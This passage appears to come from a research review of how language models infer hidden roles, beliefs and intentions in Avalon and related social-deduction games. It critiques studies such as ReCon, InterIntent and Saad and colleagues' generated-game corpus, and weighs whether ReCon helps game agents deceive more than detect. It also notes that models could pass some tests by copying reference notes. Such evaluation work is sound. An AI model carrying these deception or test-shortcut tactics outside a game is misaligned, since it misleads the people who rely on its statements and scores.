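The large models did worse in the longest games, even though more missions should give them more evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nine of the ten games that ended after three missions, but only four of the ten that went to five. The prompt may be the reason. Saad and colleagues describe it as containing the last three rounds of teams, votes and results, the latest discussion, and the model's own traces from the previous two rounds. If the large models got the same prompt, by the fifth round they could no longer see the first two missions unless their traces still mentioned them. They could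 therefore lose decisive evidence, such as a failed two-person mission in the first round that exposed the Investigator's partner.

GPT-5.4 had a fuller record when it wrote the reference traces, so the gap between 18 and 23 solved games doesn't measure reasoning alone. The small model's success in five-mission games may mean it learned what to keep in its notes.

The notes can also reveal the answer. When Saad and colleagues replaced a model's own notes from earlier rounds with the reference notes, even the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 18 of the 25 games. Simply copying the suspects from the previous round's reference notes also solves 18. This problem doesn't affect the scores in the table, because each model worked from its own notes, but it does affect the training. The small model always saw reference notes while it was learning, so it may have learned to rely on notes that, in the test,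 contained its own mistakes.

### From generated games to human ones

Saad and colleagues also tested their trained models on the 20 human games, from the viewpoint of one Servant. With five candidates there are ten possible evil pairs, so random guessing would solve 10% of the games. The version that solved 72% of the generated games solved 35% of the human ones. The untrained model solved 20% with the same prompt, and 40% with a prompt that didn't ask for tactics.

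The results look better when all 82 rounds are scored. The untrained model's F1 was 0.43 or 0.46, depending on the prompt, while the trained models averaged between 0.53 and 0.60. Saad and colleagues conclude that training improves inference round by round, although the model's final verdict depends on the training method and the prompt.

Even the first half of that conclusion needs a qualification, because the trained models named 2.1 to 3.1 suspects per round, while the untrained model named 1.2 or 1.6. Naming all five candidates in every round would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57, which is about the F1 the trained models scored. The gain could therefore come largely from naming more suspects.

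Changing the prompt had a larger effect than training. With a minimal explanation of the six-player rules, the untrained model solved one of 20 human games. It solved eight when the prompt also gave advice on weighing evidence, a fuller record of the missions, and the number of suspects to name. Some of the failures under the minimal prompt evidently occurred because it did not make clear what answer was required. Saad and colleagues did not run the four large models on the human games, so the models' scores on the generated games are weak evidence of how well they would infer human players' roles.

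The generated games differ from real ones in ways that could explain the drop. A program decided the teams, votes and mission results in advance, so players could not change a vote or a team by arguing, and evil players could not choose when to sabotage a mission. Language models then wrote all the dialogue to fit those decisions.

The assigned tactics probably made the talk too revealing. About 86% of them were available to only one side, so a model that learns to recognise a tactic can usually tell the speaker's side as well. The corpus reserves sharing evidence and giving sensible reasons for good players, but in a real game a competent evil player spends much of the time doing both.

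### Whether earlier talk exposes a lie

Detecting a lie in a single message is a narrower task than naming a role, because an evil player can tell the truth throughout a game and Merlin may have to deceive. Even so, a model that could detect lies would have a good start on inferring roles.

Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (*Looking Into The Past*, October 2026) tested this on the messages from the 20 human games. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by then, to classify each message as true or deceptive, once with the message alone and once with everything the players had said before it. With the earlier conversation, its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5%, and Clay and colleagues conclude that the context helps language models.

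Accuracy is a poor measure here because 82% of the messages are labeled "true", so a program that always answered "true" would beat Gemini in both conditions. Clay and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on true and deceptive messages. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on this measure, and Gemini went from 52.0% to 52.5%.

The two measures together imply that, without the conversation, Gemini recognised about 74% of the deceptive messages but only 30% of the true ones. With the conversation, it recognised about 26% and 79%. Seeing the conversation made the model far less suspicious but hardly any better at telling lies from honest statements.

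Clay and colleagues also trained three older kinds of text classifier on games of Mafia, labeling every message from a mafia member as a lie. The classifiers mostly classified everything as true, and including the earlier conversation did not improve their results.

The labels may be part of the difficulty. Clay and colleagues took them from the original dataset. Stepputtis and colleagues say they marked types of lie in that dataset only for evil players, so a bluff by Merlin would count as true. Clay and colleagues also tried labelling messages themselves and found it hard.

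### What talk adds beyond missions and votes

Mission results alone rarely identify the evil players. For each of their 250 games, Saad and colleagues worked out which pairs of players could be evil, given that every failed team must include an evil player and that the Investigator is good. Just 12 games had only one possible pair. Choosing at random among the possible pairs would be right in about 81 of the 250 games, whereas the reference traces were right in 233. Saad and colleagues attribute the difference to the dialogue.

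In 44 games, the mission results ruled out none of the six possible pairs. The reference traces still had the right pair in 39 of these games, where the evidence had to come from talk, votes or the choice of teams.

Some of it may have come from the votes. Under Saad and colleagues' printed voting rule, a good player votes no only when a team has drawn enough suspicion from earlier failures, which can't happen before the third round. A no vote in the first two rounds would then prove that the voter is evil. The rule may not match the finished corpus exactly, since a good player votes no in the second round of a sample game in the paper. A model trained on such games could still learn a voting pattern that comes from the generator and that no human player follows.

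Talk seems to add much less in the human games, at least when a program takes it literally. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that rules out impossible combinations of roles and weighs the rest by what players claim. From an outside observer's position, the solver gave each player's exact role an average probability of 0.28 with only the hard evidence, 0.33 with the players' claims added, and 0.34 with votes, team proposals and milder suspicions also added. The paper's figure for random guessing is 0.27.

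Votes and proposals can help a solver infer roles, though not reliably. Xu and colleagues tested this on a large collection of online games with no recorded conversation. Adding votes and proposals raised the solver's score from 0.29 to 0.33 in six-player games but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.26 in five-player games.

The conversations may have contained more evidence than these small gains suggest. A solver that reduces a message to "player 2 says player 4 is evil" discards information about who hesitated, who changed their mind and who was answering whom. People who read the same games in full identified the evil players much more often than the 2023 models did. But those readers didn't also judge the games without the chat, so it's unclear how much the chat helped them.

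Li and colleagues' results suggest that a skilled listener may get more from a conversation than language models do. In 25 of their recorded games, one experienced player wrote notes during each round on what the others were doing. Eleven models then tried to infer every player's role, round by round, with and without the notes. The notes made the models more accurate, both at identifying exact roles and when Merlin and Percival counted as one group and the two evil players as another. Without the notes, most models had trouble identifying exact roles, and prompting them to read as the player rather than as an outsider made little difference.

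The notes also contained the player's own conclusions, such as a suspicion that player 2 was evil. A model could therefore improve by repeating a good player's conclusions, much as it could solve most of the generated test games by copying the previous reference answer. His notes from games where he was Merlin would have been especially helpful, since he knew who was evil before anyone spoke.

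## Tracking what other players know and intend

A reader can correctly name the evil players by working out what everyone knew and wanted, or just by noticing that evil players talk in a certain way. Correct names don't show which method the reader used, so some researchers have also asked models what the players know and want.

### Percival and the two Merlins

Wang and colleagues describe an inference that a language model missed while playing Percival, who knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana but not which is which. One of the two proposed a team that included the other. Wang and colleagues say that a skilled human would quickly see that the proposer must be Morgana.

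Suppose the two candidates are players 2 and 5, and player 2 proposes a team of himself and player 5. Percival can then reason as follows.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| One of players 2 and 5 is Merlin, and the other is Morgana. | Percival's private knowledge |
| If player 2 is Merlin, then player 5 is Morgana. | Elimination |
| In that case, player 2 knows that player 5 is evil. | A second-order belief, about what Merlin knows |
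| Merlin wants missions to succeed, so he wouldn't choose someone he knows is evil. | A belief about Merlin's aims and how he plays |
| Player 2 did choose player 5, so player 2 is Morgana and player 5 is Merlin. | Elimination |

Once Percival works out which candidate is Merlin, he knows whom to protect and has only three possible evil pairs to consider instead of six. But he can vote without working this out, because both candidates are on the team and he already knows that one of them is Morgana. A model playing Percival could reject the team for that reason alone, so its vote wouldn't show whether it had identified Merlin.

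The inference is certain only if Merlin never proposes Morgana. Let m be the chance that Merlin would choose her, and q the chance that Morgana would choose Merlin. If Percival had no earlier reason to favour either candidate, then

probability that the proposer is Morgana = q / (q + m)

Morgana doesn't know who Merlin is, so if she picks one of the four good players at random for a two-person team, she has a 1 in 4 chance of picking Merlin. Percival knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. When one of them leads and picks the other, Percival can be certain the leader is Morgana if Merlin would never pick her, but only 83% sure if Merlin would pick her one time in 20. If Merlin picked at random from all five other players, Percival would be 56% sure, barely better than chance.

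Merlin may propose evil players to hide what he knows from the Assassin. He has the most reason to do this on the third and fifth missions of a six-player game, which take four players each. Only four players are good, so a Merlin who insists on a team with no evil players has to name the entire good side. But if he includes Morgana, Percival may mistake him for Morgana and start trusting the real Morgana. He could include the Assassin instead, which would make him look ignorant without misleading Percival about which of the two is Merlin.

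The wording of the prompt matters too. Ellawela told the model playing Percival that one of the two players it saw was Merlin and that the other "might be Morgana". In a game with both roles, the other is certainly Morgana, so any team that includes both players has an evil member. A model that took "might" literally couldn't be sure of that.

Wang and colleagues give only one example of the missed inference, from a study that used 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The example shows that a model could miss the inference, but not how often models did or which step went wrong. The model may not have considered what Merlin knew, or it may have considered this and thought Merlin was bluffing.

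### Guessing what a speaker intended

A player's intentions are harder to check than their role because no card records them. *InterIntent* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024) therefore had players choose their intentions from a list before they spoke. GPT-3.5 played 40 five-player games and GPT-4 played five. On each turn, the model thought about the other players' roles, picked two or three intentions, and wrote out its thoughts and a statement. It then considered how the others would take the statement and could revise it, a procedure adapted from Wang and colleagues.

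The list included intentions to question, defend, persuade, cooperate and deceive. One was to express concern about a player from a failed mission and suggest leaving that player off the team. Liu and colleagues used the recorded choices for four tasks, which they matched to four parts of social intelligence.

| Task | What the model had to do | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People, GPT-3.5's games | People, GPT-4's games |
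|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting (awareness of the situation) | Choose intentions that fit the game so far | 87.5% | 88.8% | – | – |
| Following (self-regulation) | Carry out the chosen intentions | 47.5% | 64.8% | – | – |
| Summarising (self-awareness) | Name its own intentions from its thoughts and speech | 69.5 | 83.8 | 75.2 | 83.3 |
| Guessing (theory of mind) | Name a player's intentions from speech alone | 31.7 | 46.9 | 61.3 | 65.2 |

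The first two rows give the share of answers that human annotators accepted, and the last two give F1 scores out of 100. Each model's scores come from its own games.

The 88% for selecting intentions was measured against a low standard. Annotators accepted an intention unless it contradicted the facts, the player's role or another chosen intention. For example, they would reject a plan to ask why someone hadn't voted if everyone had. They didn't judge whether the intention was a good idea, and many intentions on the list would probably pass in almost any situation.

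Following an intention was harder. To score five out of five, a statement had to carry out the intention clearly and include the necessary details, such as which player the speaker distrusted. A statement that just repeated the intention scored two. Raters also disagreed more about these scores than about whether an intention was reasonable.

Summarising intentions is largely a reading task because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the models' private thoughts often state them outright. GPT-4 did about as well as people, but a model can extract a stated plan from its own notes without understanding why it acted.

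Only the guessing task concerns what another player is thinking. Liu and colleagues put the overall gap between the models and people at 20%, but its size depends on the model. GPT-4 scored 16 points below people on GPT-3.5's speeches and 18 below on its own. GPT-3.5 scored 30 points below people on its own speeches and 40 below on GPT-4's. The human scores came from three students, so they are only a rough measure of what people can do.

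The correct answer in this task is the intention the speaker selected, whether or not the speech expressed it. The models often failed to carry out their intentions, so even a perfect judge of what a speech was meant to achieve would get some answers wrong. A speech could also make the task too easy by copying the wording of the intention, since a guesser could then match phrases without thinking about the speaker. These problems affected people and models alike, so they don't explain why people scored higher, but they make it hard to tell what ability produced the difference.

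The task also seems to require little memory of the game, unlike noticing that someone's story has changed since the first mission. People's scores hardly changed from round to round, and Liu and colleagues suggest that participants judged intentions mainly from what the speaker had just said. Extra context from earlier rounds didn't reliably help the models either.

Liu and colleagues also found a link between how well a side handled intentions and whether it won. They gave each side a point for every acceptable intention and divided the total by the number of players on that side. The good side usually scored higher than the evil side even in games it lost, but its lead was larger in games it won. They conclude that good players have to outperform evil ones by a wide margin to win because they start with less information.

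The study's design gives reasons to doubt how much this link means. Liu and colleagues annotated only intentions that seemed to affect the outcome in five initial games, so some connection with winning was likely from the start. They added up acceptable intentions instead of averaging them, so a side could also score higher by having more intentions in the sample. The comparison covered only selecting and following intentions, so it gives no evidence that models better at guessing other players' intentions won more games.

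Liu and colleagues also describe how a player can benefit from a mistake. A good player might attack an evil one for a factually wrong reason, and the others might go along with it. Judged by win rate alone, the good side's gain from this false belief would look like skilled play.

### Recognising how one player reasons

One player may reach a conclusion by watching the votes, while another reaches the same one by asking awkward questions to see who gets nervous. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn how a particular person plays and use that knowledge in new games.

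The subject was picked at random from 73 experienced players recruited for the study. He watched five games and commented on them from another player's point of view, then played in 25 himself. The games were in Mandarin, with at most 30 seconds for each turn. His notes from each round included what he planned to do next, and after each game he wrote a reflection on the important moments. Three expert annotators guided him throughout, so the notes may reflect some of their ways of thinking as well as his own.

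Each of the 11 models first read the five watched games and wrote a profile of the subject. The smaller GLM-4-9B produced vague descriptions, such as that he was "logical and objective". DeepSeek-R1 called him an "analytical assassin" who hides how well he is analysing the game and asks probing questions to draw out information. The models then used their profiles in four tasks:

- identify the subject among six anonymous players
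- fill in the players' numbers that Li and colleagues had removed from his reflections after each game
- do the same for his notes, one round at a time
- infer every player's role from his position.

The role-inference results in the previous section showed that his notes helped. The other three tasks test more directly whether the models could follow his reasoning.

For the identification task, Li and colleagues added a comparison method that does not use the profile. A small language model converts each player's remarks and the subject's notes into numerical summaries, and the method ranks players by how similar their remarks are to the notes. The table gives selected results in percent.

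| Reader | Subject ranked first | Subject in top three | First choice agrees with text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.0 | 61.6 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.8 | 54.4 | 27.2 |
| o3-mini | 20.0 | 57.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| Yi1.5-34B | 10.4 | 45.6 | 16.0 |
| Text similarity | 16.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Random guess | 16.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

None of these models clearly recognised him. DeepSeek-R1's 24% is six of the 25 games, and a random guesser would get at least six right nearly a quarter of the time. GPT-4o put him in its top three more often than chance, but its first choice was no better than random.

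Li and colleagues conclude that most models relied on similar wording, while DeepSeek-R1 showed early signs of recognising a style of reasoning. The last column gives little support to either claim. The models agreed with the text-similarity method between 14% and 29% of the time, and two readers choosing at random would agree about 17% of the time. With 25 games, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

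The low scores are surprising because the models also had the subject's notes from those games, in which he sometimes wrote whom he planned to accuse next. A model could in principle have identified him by checking which player then made that accusation, without understanding his style.

The models filled in the reflections easily when they had his notes, but found it much harder without them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the notes make the task close to summarising. Three human experts remained accurate in both conditions. They could apparently connect a general remark, such as that a certain player never voiced doubt, with several rounds of that player's silence.

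DeepSeek-R1 also did best at restoring players' numbers in the round-by-round notes, with 50.3% correct. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o each got about 44%, and o3-mini got 27%. Providing the subject's notes from the previous round changed the scores by −3.5 to +1.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4 points, or about 11 of the 791 questions.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models treat each round separately and don't build on earlier beliefs. But some questions may not need the earlier notes. If the subject wrote that someone's last statement sounded too eager, the best evidence is in the current round. A fairer test of memory would use only notes that make no sense without an earlier event.

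Li and colleagues annotated only one player, so it remains unclear whether the models could apply his style. DeepSeek-R1 might have done equally well with someone else's profile, in which case general skill at Avalon would explain its success.

### Telling belief tracking from shortcuts

Similar doubts apply to tests of theory of mind outside Avalon. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look requires separating her outdated belief from the marble's real position. *Jev-ToM* (2026) recounts that models could solve some early tests of this type by using patterns in the answers, and that small changes to familiar questions exposed failures that a good average score had hidden.

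A model may also answer questions about false beliefs correctly by using a more general ability. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) examined the inner workings of two models and found that they used the same mechanism for questions about false beliefs, photographs and computer code. The mechanism detects that two states of affairs differ, such as where an object is and where someone thinks it is. The study leaves open whether the models also reason about minds, and it covers only first-order beliefs.

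Percival's inference requires more than noticing such a difference. Nobody in the example has a false belief, but Percival has to work out what Merlin would not do, given what Merlin knows and wants. Even here, a model could skip that reasoning if it had learned the rule of thumb that whoever proposes the other Merlin candidate is Morgana.

A small change to the rules would expose this shortcut. If Merlin couldn't see that Morgana is evil, just as he can't see Mordred in some versions of the game, he might choose her as readily as he would a Servant. Percival would then learn almost nothing from the proposal about which candidate was Merlin. A model that tracked Merlin's knowledge would give an uncertain answer, while one that relied on the maxim would still name the proposer as Morgana.

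Researchers can also ask about the same belief in several ways. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which some participants lacked information that others had, then asked different types of question that required the same reasoning. The models of the time did much worse than people. A later rerun of a belief-tracking benchmark on newer models, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, considers a strict measure that gives credit only if a model answers every question about a scenario correctly. For a model playing Percival, the questions could be whether Merlin knows player 5's side, whether Merlin would choose player 5, and which candidate is Merlin. If the model named Merlin correctly but its answers were inconsistent, that would show that the correct name was partly luck.

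Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) object more broadly in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. As *Observer, Not Player* (2025) explains the argument, many tests measure whether a model can predict what others will do (literal theory of mind), but not whether it can adapt to new partners (functional theory of mind). Guessing an intention in InterIntent is a literal test, because the guess comes after the game and can't change anyone's behaviour. A model could pass it and still fail to use such inferences in a live discussion.

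Researchers can also ask models about their beliefs during play and check the answers against the players' true roles. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that, after every public remark in a game of Mafia, asks players who they think holds which role. It asks in a copy of the conversation, so the answers never enter the game, and researchers can compare them with later votes. Mirakhor (2026) asked models for their beliefs at fixed points in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which a crew tries to identify hidden impostors. Ratings based on wins reflected how well models detected impostors but not how well they deceived others, which only the recorded beliefs revealed.

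Both tools focus mainly on roles or the effects of deception. In Avalon, roles stay fixed, but players' beliefs about each other change with almost every vote and remark. Saad and colleagues include second-order beliefs in their Investigator's notes, but they count a game as solved based only on the list of suspects.

The models in InterIntent are also long out of date. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had current models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, another game with a good and an evil team. He describes evil players improvising bluffs and carrying out secret schemes together, and good players pooling their reasoning to uncover them. The models still had trouble with long-term strategy. These descriptions don't measure beliefs, but they indicate that GPT-4's weak guesses are a poor guide to what models can do now.

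More controlled tests have had mixed results. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* adapts two classic psychology experiments to a board game and finds that the reasoning models it tested did significantly worse than older models. By contrast, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, found that only frontier models reliably coordinated with their partners in a two-player dialogue game where each player has different information.

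In Rocca and colleagues' game, models failed mainly because they lost track of who knew what. For instance, they would treat something they knew privately as if both players knew it. A Merlin who made the same mistake would leak what he knows to the Assassin.

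## Recursive contemplation: checking a statement from other players' viewpoints

In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed recursive contemplation (ReCon), a method for catching leaks of hidden information before a player speaks. It has a language model draft a statement, predict how players in the other roles would interpret it, and then revise it. The method needs extra prompts but no further training. They published a conference version in 2024 as *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling*.

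### One turn, step by step

In the table below, H is the discussion so far, K is the private knowledge from the player's role, G is the player's latest guess about everyone's roles, and p is the instructions for the current task, such as discussing a proposed team. The sign ~ means that the model writes what is on the left after reading what is in the brackets.

| Step | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Update the guess about roles | G′ ~ Guess(H, K, G) |
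| Think privately | T ~ Think(H, K, G′, p) |
| Draft a statement | S ~ Draft(T, G′, H, K, p) |
| Imagine how each role would hear the draft | O ~ Imagine(S, K, H) |
| Revise the thought and the statement | T′, S′ ~ Revise(T, S, H, O, K, p) |
| Speak | H ← H + S′ |

Wang and colleagues call everything up to the draft "formulation", and they call the imagining and revising "refinement". The other players see only the revised statement, S′.

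They also print the log of a game in which Merlin doubts the first proposed team. Player 1 is Morgana, player 2 is Merlin, player 3 is Percival, player 5 is the Assassin, and players 4 and 6 are Servants. Player 1 leads and proposes a team of himself and player 3. The log contains only public statements and votes, so the private steps here illustrate how Merlin's turn could go.

1. Merlin marks players 1 and 5 as certainly evil. He knows the others are good but not which roles they have.
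2. He thinks the team is bad because it includes player 1, and he wants the others to reject it.
3. He drafts a statement that player 1 is evil and everyone should vote no.
4. He imagines how each role would hear this. No mission has taken place yet, so a Servant would see no grounds for the accusation. Percival, who knows that player 1 or player 2 is Merlin, might guess which. The Assassin would wonder how player 2 could possibly know.
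5. He keeps the aim but drops the accusation, and looks for an objection that a Servant could also make.
6. He speaks.

In the game, Merlin said that the players were still getting to know one another's styles and should consider a different team. This statement doesn't reveal his role. Of the five players other than the leader, only Percival voted for the leader's proposed team, and it was rejected.

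Merlin gave the Assassin no clues to his identity, but his caution also left Percival, his best ally, with no reason to distrust Morgana. Percival backed Morgana's proposal and said he hoped player 2 would add more to the discussion.

The equations also leave gaps. The model carries its guess about roles into the next turn, but not the reactions it imagined, so it has to work out again from the discussion what others may believe about it. It imagines how a role such as the Assassin would react, rather than a particular player such as player 5, and that step does not take the updated role guess as an input. The model must mark each role guess "Certain" or "Unknown", so it cannot record a strong suspicion. The procedure checks only what players say, not how they vote.

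### Results in full games

Wang and colleagues compared ReCon with ordinary chain of thought in six-player games, using ChatGPT and Claude 2. To test the good side, they matched good players using ReCon, or a version of it with parts removed, against evil players using chain of thought. To test the evil side, they matched evil players using ReCon against good players who also used it, because they thought the game favoured evil. They tested the evil side only with ChatGPT.

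The table gives the main ChatGPT results in percent. The evil side's 16.7% is simply what remains after the good side's wins.

| Good side | Evil side | Good wins | Evil wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Chain of thought | 15.0 | 85.0 |
| ReCon | Chain of thought | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4 (as printed) | 70.6 |
| Chain of thought | ReCon | not reported | not reported |

The win rates for games with ReCon on both sides, 19.4% for good and 70.6% for evil, add up to only 90%. The 19.4% is most likely a misprint for 29.4%. A rate of 70.6% is 12 wins in 17 games, which leaves five wins, or 29.4%, for the good side. The other possible one-digit correction, 80.6% for the evil side, would require at least 31 games, and the other rates fit smaller samples. For example, 15.0% is three wins in 20 games and 83.3% is 15 in 18. Some games may have dropped out because a model's reply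 didn't follow the required format, which happened up to a tenth of the time.

Even with so few games, the rise from 15.0% to 83.3% is far too large to be due to chance. But the players using ReCon also had a better model. They used GPT-3.5 for their first thoughts and drafts and GPT-4 to refine them, while the players using chain of thought had only GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran chain of thought entirely on GPT-4, and the good side won 40.0% of games. The stronger model alone could account for 25 of the 68 points. The remaining gap, between 40.0% and 83.3%, is still unlikely to be due to chance.

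ReCon also takes more computation. The model answers four prompts before it speaks, while chain of thought can produce a thought and a statement in one reply. A useful control would be a player that revises its draft just as often without imagining anyone else's viewpoint. The tests that removed parts of ReCon come closest to that control. Leaving out the role guess or the imagined reactions lowered the good side's success rate with both ChatGPT and Claude. The Claude results are cleaner evidence because one model did all the steps.

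Refinement made the most difference on the evil side, while the role guess and the imagined reactions mattered most on the good side. This makes sense because evil players already know which side everyone is on and have more to gain from checking their words. However, removing refinement from ChatGPT also removed GPT-4, so the test can't separate the effect of refinement from the effect of using a better model.

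Some of ReCon's gain may have come from correcting the misunderstanding that also appeared in AvalonBench, where a Servant wanted both sides represented on a team. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the Assassin suggests replacing a good player with an evil one for balance. A Servant using chain of thought agrees and concludes that evil players can help the mission succeed. With ReCon, the Servant rejects this idea of balance.

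Wang and colleagues also noticed that their players sounded too formal, and told them to talk more like people. The good side's success rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and to 70.0% when the players also had to think like people. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitating people can hurt performance. But if the first two rates each come from 18 games, the first drop is a difference of one win, from 15 to 14.

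### Whether it helps detection more than deception

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReCon could also make evil players better at deceiving, but they argue that it is more effective at detecting deception than at practising it. Their evidence is that the evil side's win rate fell from 85.0% to 70.6% when both sides switched from chain of thought to ReCon.

The full set of results gives much weaker support for this. Giving ReCon to the good side alone raised its win rate by 68 points. Giving it to the evil side as well raised the evil side's win rate from 16.7% to 70.6%, a gain of 54 points. That left the evil side 14 points below its original win rate, a difference of about two or three games, which could easily be chance.

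The good side's win rate is also a poor measure of how well its players spot evil ones, because ReCon could have raised it just by stopping Merlin and Percival from leaking their roles.

The evil players were also prompted to fail missions by default, even at the risk of revealing themselves, which made hiding harder. They might have gained more from ReCon if they had been free to let early missions succeed.

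Rahimirad and colleagues later tested ReCon with GPT-4.1 in six-player games without special roles. In each game, all four good players used one method and both evil players used one method, with 20 games for each pairing of methods. The table shows the percentage of games the good side won.

| Good side | Random evil players | Evil players using ReCon | Evil players using DeepSeek-R1 | Evil players using o4-mini |
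|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCon | 80 | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| o4-mini | 70 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

ReCon did much better on the evil side. Against these three good sides, evil players using ReCon won 49 of 60 games, compared with 31 for DeepSeek-R1 and 27 for o4-mini. Good players using ReCon won only 18 of 60 games against the three evil sides played by language models, while DeepSeek-R1 won 39 and o4-mini 16. Rahimirad and colleagues' own agent, which keeps its beliefs in a separate program, also won least often against ReCon.

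These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that ReCon mainly helps the side trying to detect deception. But they don't prove that it favours deception, because GPT-4.1 played no games under ordinary prompting and may simply have been good at playing evil. The game also had no Merlin, so good players lost one of the main benefits of checking what their statements might reveal.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* provides the missing comparison with a simpler prompting method, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The comparison uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and covers 500 games of five-player Avalon and 500 of Werewolf, with each player's method picked at random from a pool of six. The table gives win rates in percent.

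| Game and side | ReAct | ReCon |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, good | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| Avalon, evil | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| Werewolf, villagers | 17.5 | 24.0 |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 79.0 | 66.7 |

In Avalon, ReCon raised the win rate by about three percentage points for both good and evil players. Each method filled only about 417 of the 2,500 seats, so both differences could be due to chance. Strategist, a search method, did better than ReCon on both sides, winning 77.6% of its games as a good player and 27.0% as an evil one.

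The Werewolf results fit the original claim better. The uninformed majority did better with ReCon, and the werewolves did noticeably worse. The werewolves may have done worse because repeatedly revising their words made them sound evasive, but win rates can't confirm this.

The gains are tiny compared with the 68 points in the original study. A player in these mixed games usually had teammates who used other methods, which limited how much one careful speaker could help the team. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, and prompts that stopped the models of 2023 from announcing their roles may add little for a model that rarely does so. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash is old by now, and it is an open question how much ReCon would help the leading models of late 2026 in a full game.

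### GPT-4's verdicts on single responses

Winning depends on everyone at the table, so Wang and colleagues also compared individual responses. They had ChatGPT play 20 full games and saved the prompts given to players on the good side. For each prompt they generated four responses, one each with ReCon, ReCon without refinement, ReCon without formulation, and chain of thought, for a total of more than 2,300. GPT-4 then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and chose the better one on each of six measures.

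| Measure | The better response |
|---|---|
| Concealment | gives away less that the player should hide |
| Logic | analyses the game more consistently and sensibly |
| Contribution | does more to help the player's side win |
| Persuasiveness | is more likely to influence other players' decisions |
| Information | contains more that is useful |
| Creativity | offers more original views or strategies |

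GPT-4 preferred ReCon to chain of thought on all six measures. On most of them, keeping both formulation and refinement also gave better results. The main exception was persuasiveness, where both versions that began with formulation did worse than expected. Wang and colleagues conclude from the game logs that thinking first made the players speak more concisely and make fewer rousing appeals to unite against evil.

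Players who guessed roles but never refined their drafts concealed less than players who skipped the guess. Imagining the others' reactions didn't improve concealment unless the player had also thought privately before drafting. A plausible explanation for the first result is that a player who has just written down who is evil has more to give away, and so needs to review the draft before speaking.

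The concealment scores cover only Merlin and Percival. The whole comparison leaves out evil players, so it doesn't measure how well ReCon helps them pose as good.

One printed comparison shows that some of the measures relate only loosely to good play. Percival has to comment on a team of players 2 and 3, the Assassin and Morgana. With chain of thought, he supports the team and agrees that it should include an evil player for balance. With ReCon, he calls player 2's inclusion fair but suggests adding player 4 and either himself or player 5, all of whom are good. GPT-4 preferred the ReCon response for concealment, logic, contribution and creativity, but found the chain-of-thought response more persuasive and more informative, even though it supported sending both evil players on the mission.

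GPT-4 was also a questionable judge for this comparison. It had probably written ReCon's refined statements itself, and language models tend to favour their own writing. For every measure except concealment, it read the private thoughts along with the statement. A ReCon response contained an original and a revised version of both, so GPT-4 had more reasoning to give credit for. Players never heard most of these statements, so the persuasiveness score is GPT-4's prediction of what would persuade others, with no votes to check it against.

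### Whether the role guesses were right

ReCon makes the model write down a guess about every player's role before each statement. Comparing those guesses with the actual roles would show directly whether the method improves role inference. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison and instead evaluate ReCon using win rates, GPT-4's preferences and examples.

In one example, players 1 and 2 go on a mission that fails, and player 2 then goes on one that succeeds. Player 1 blames player 2 for the failure. A Servant using ReCon isn't convinced and warns against putting player 1 on the next team. The Servant's suspicion is sensible, though it could be wrong, since an evil player 2 could have let the second mission succeed. But the Servant could have reached it from the mission results alone, without considering anyone else's viewpoint.

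In another example, Percival contradicts himself within a single private thought. He first recalls that players 1 and 6 are Merlin and Morgana, then treats players 3 and 6 as the two candidates. This is a more basic error than missing an inference, because the model failed to keep track of a fact in its instructions. Imagining how others will hear a statement won't help a player much if he already has his own information wrong.

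The printed game log also shows that players' votes didn't always match their statements. After the players rejected Morgana's team, Merlin proposed players 3 and 6, who were both good. Player 3 called the team suitable but voted against it, and the players rejected that team too. Player 3, the next leader, then proposed the same team. This time player 6 said the pair seemed apt but voted no. The team still passed the vote, and the mission succeeded.

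A person might vote like this to look independent, but neither player had an obvious reason to block a team he had just praised. Their private thoughts from those turns would show whether they had changed their minds or voted badly. Without those thoughts, the log is a good example of why we can't infer a player's beliefs from his vote alone.

Rahimirad and colleagues used votes as a rough measure of belief. They counted a vote against a team as a prediction that it included an evil player, and checked the predictions against the real roles. ReCon's predictions became less accurate in the fifth round, when the record was longest. The model may have lost track of earlier evidence, or it may have voted against its own judgement, as the players in the game log may have done.

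The most recent evidence comes from the reasoning traces in Saad and colleagues' corpus of generated games. GPT-5.4 produced two versions of each trace, one with ReAct and one with ReCon, over 1,000 rounds. The ReAct prompt had the model identify the most important open question, pick a piece of evidence from the record and work out what it implied. The model then checked its suspicion against a player's statement or vote. With ReCon, the model considered how each player would behave if good or evil, formed a first judgement, and then reviewed it.

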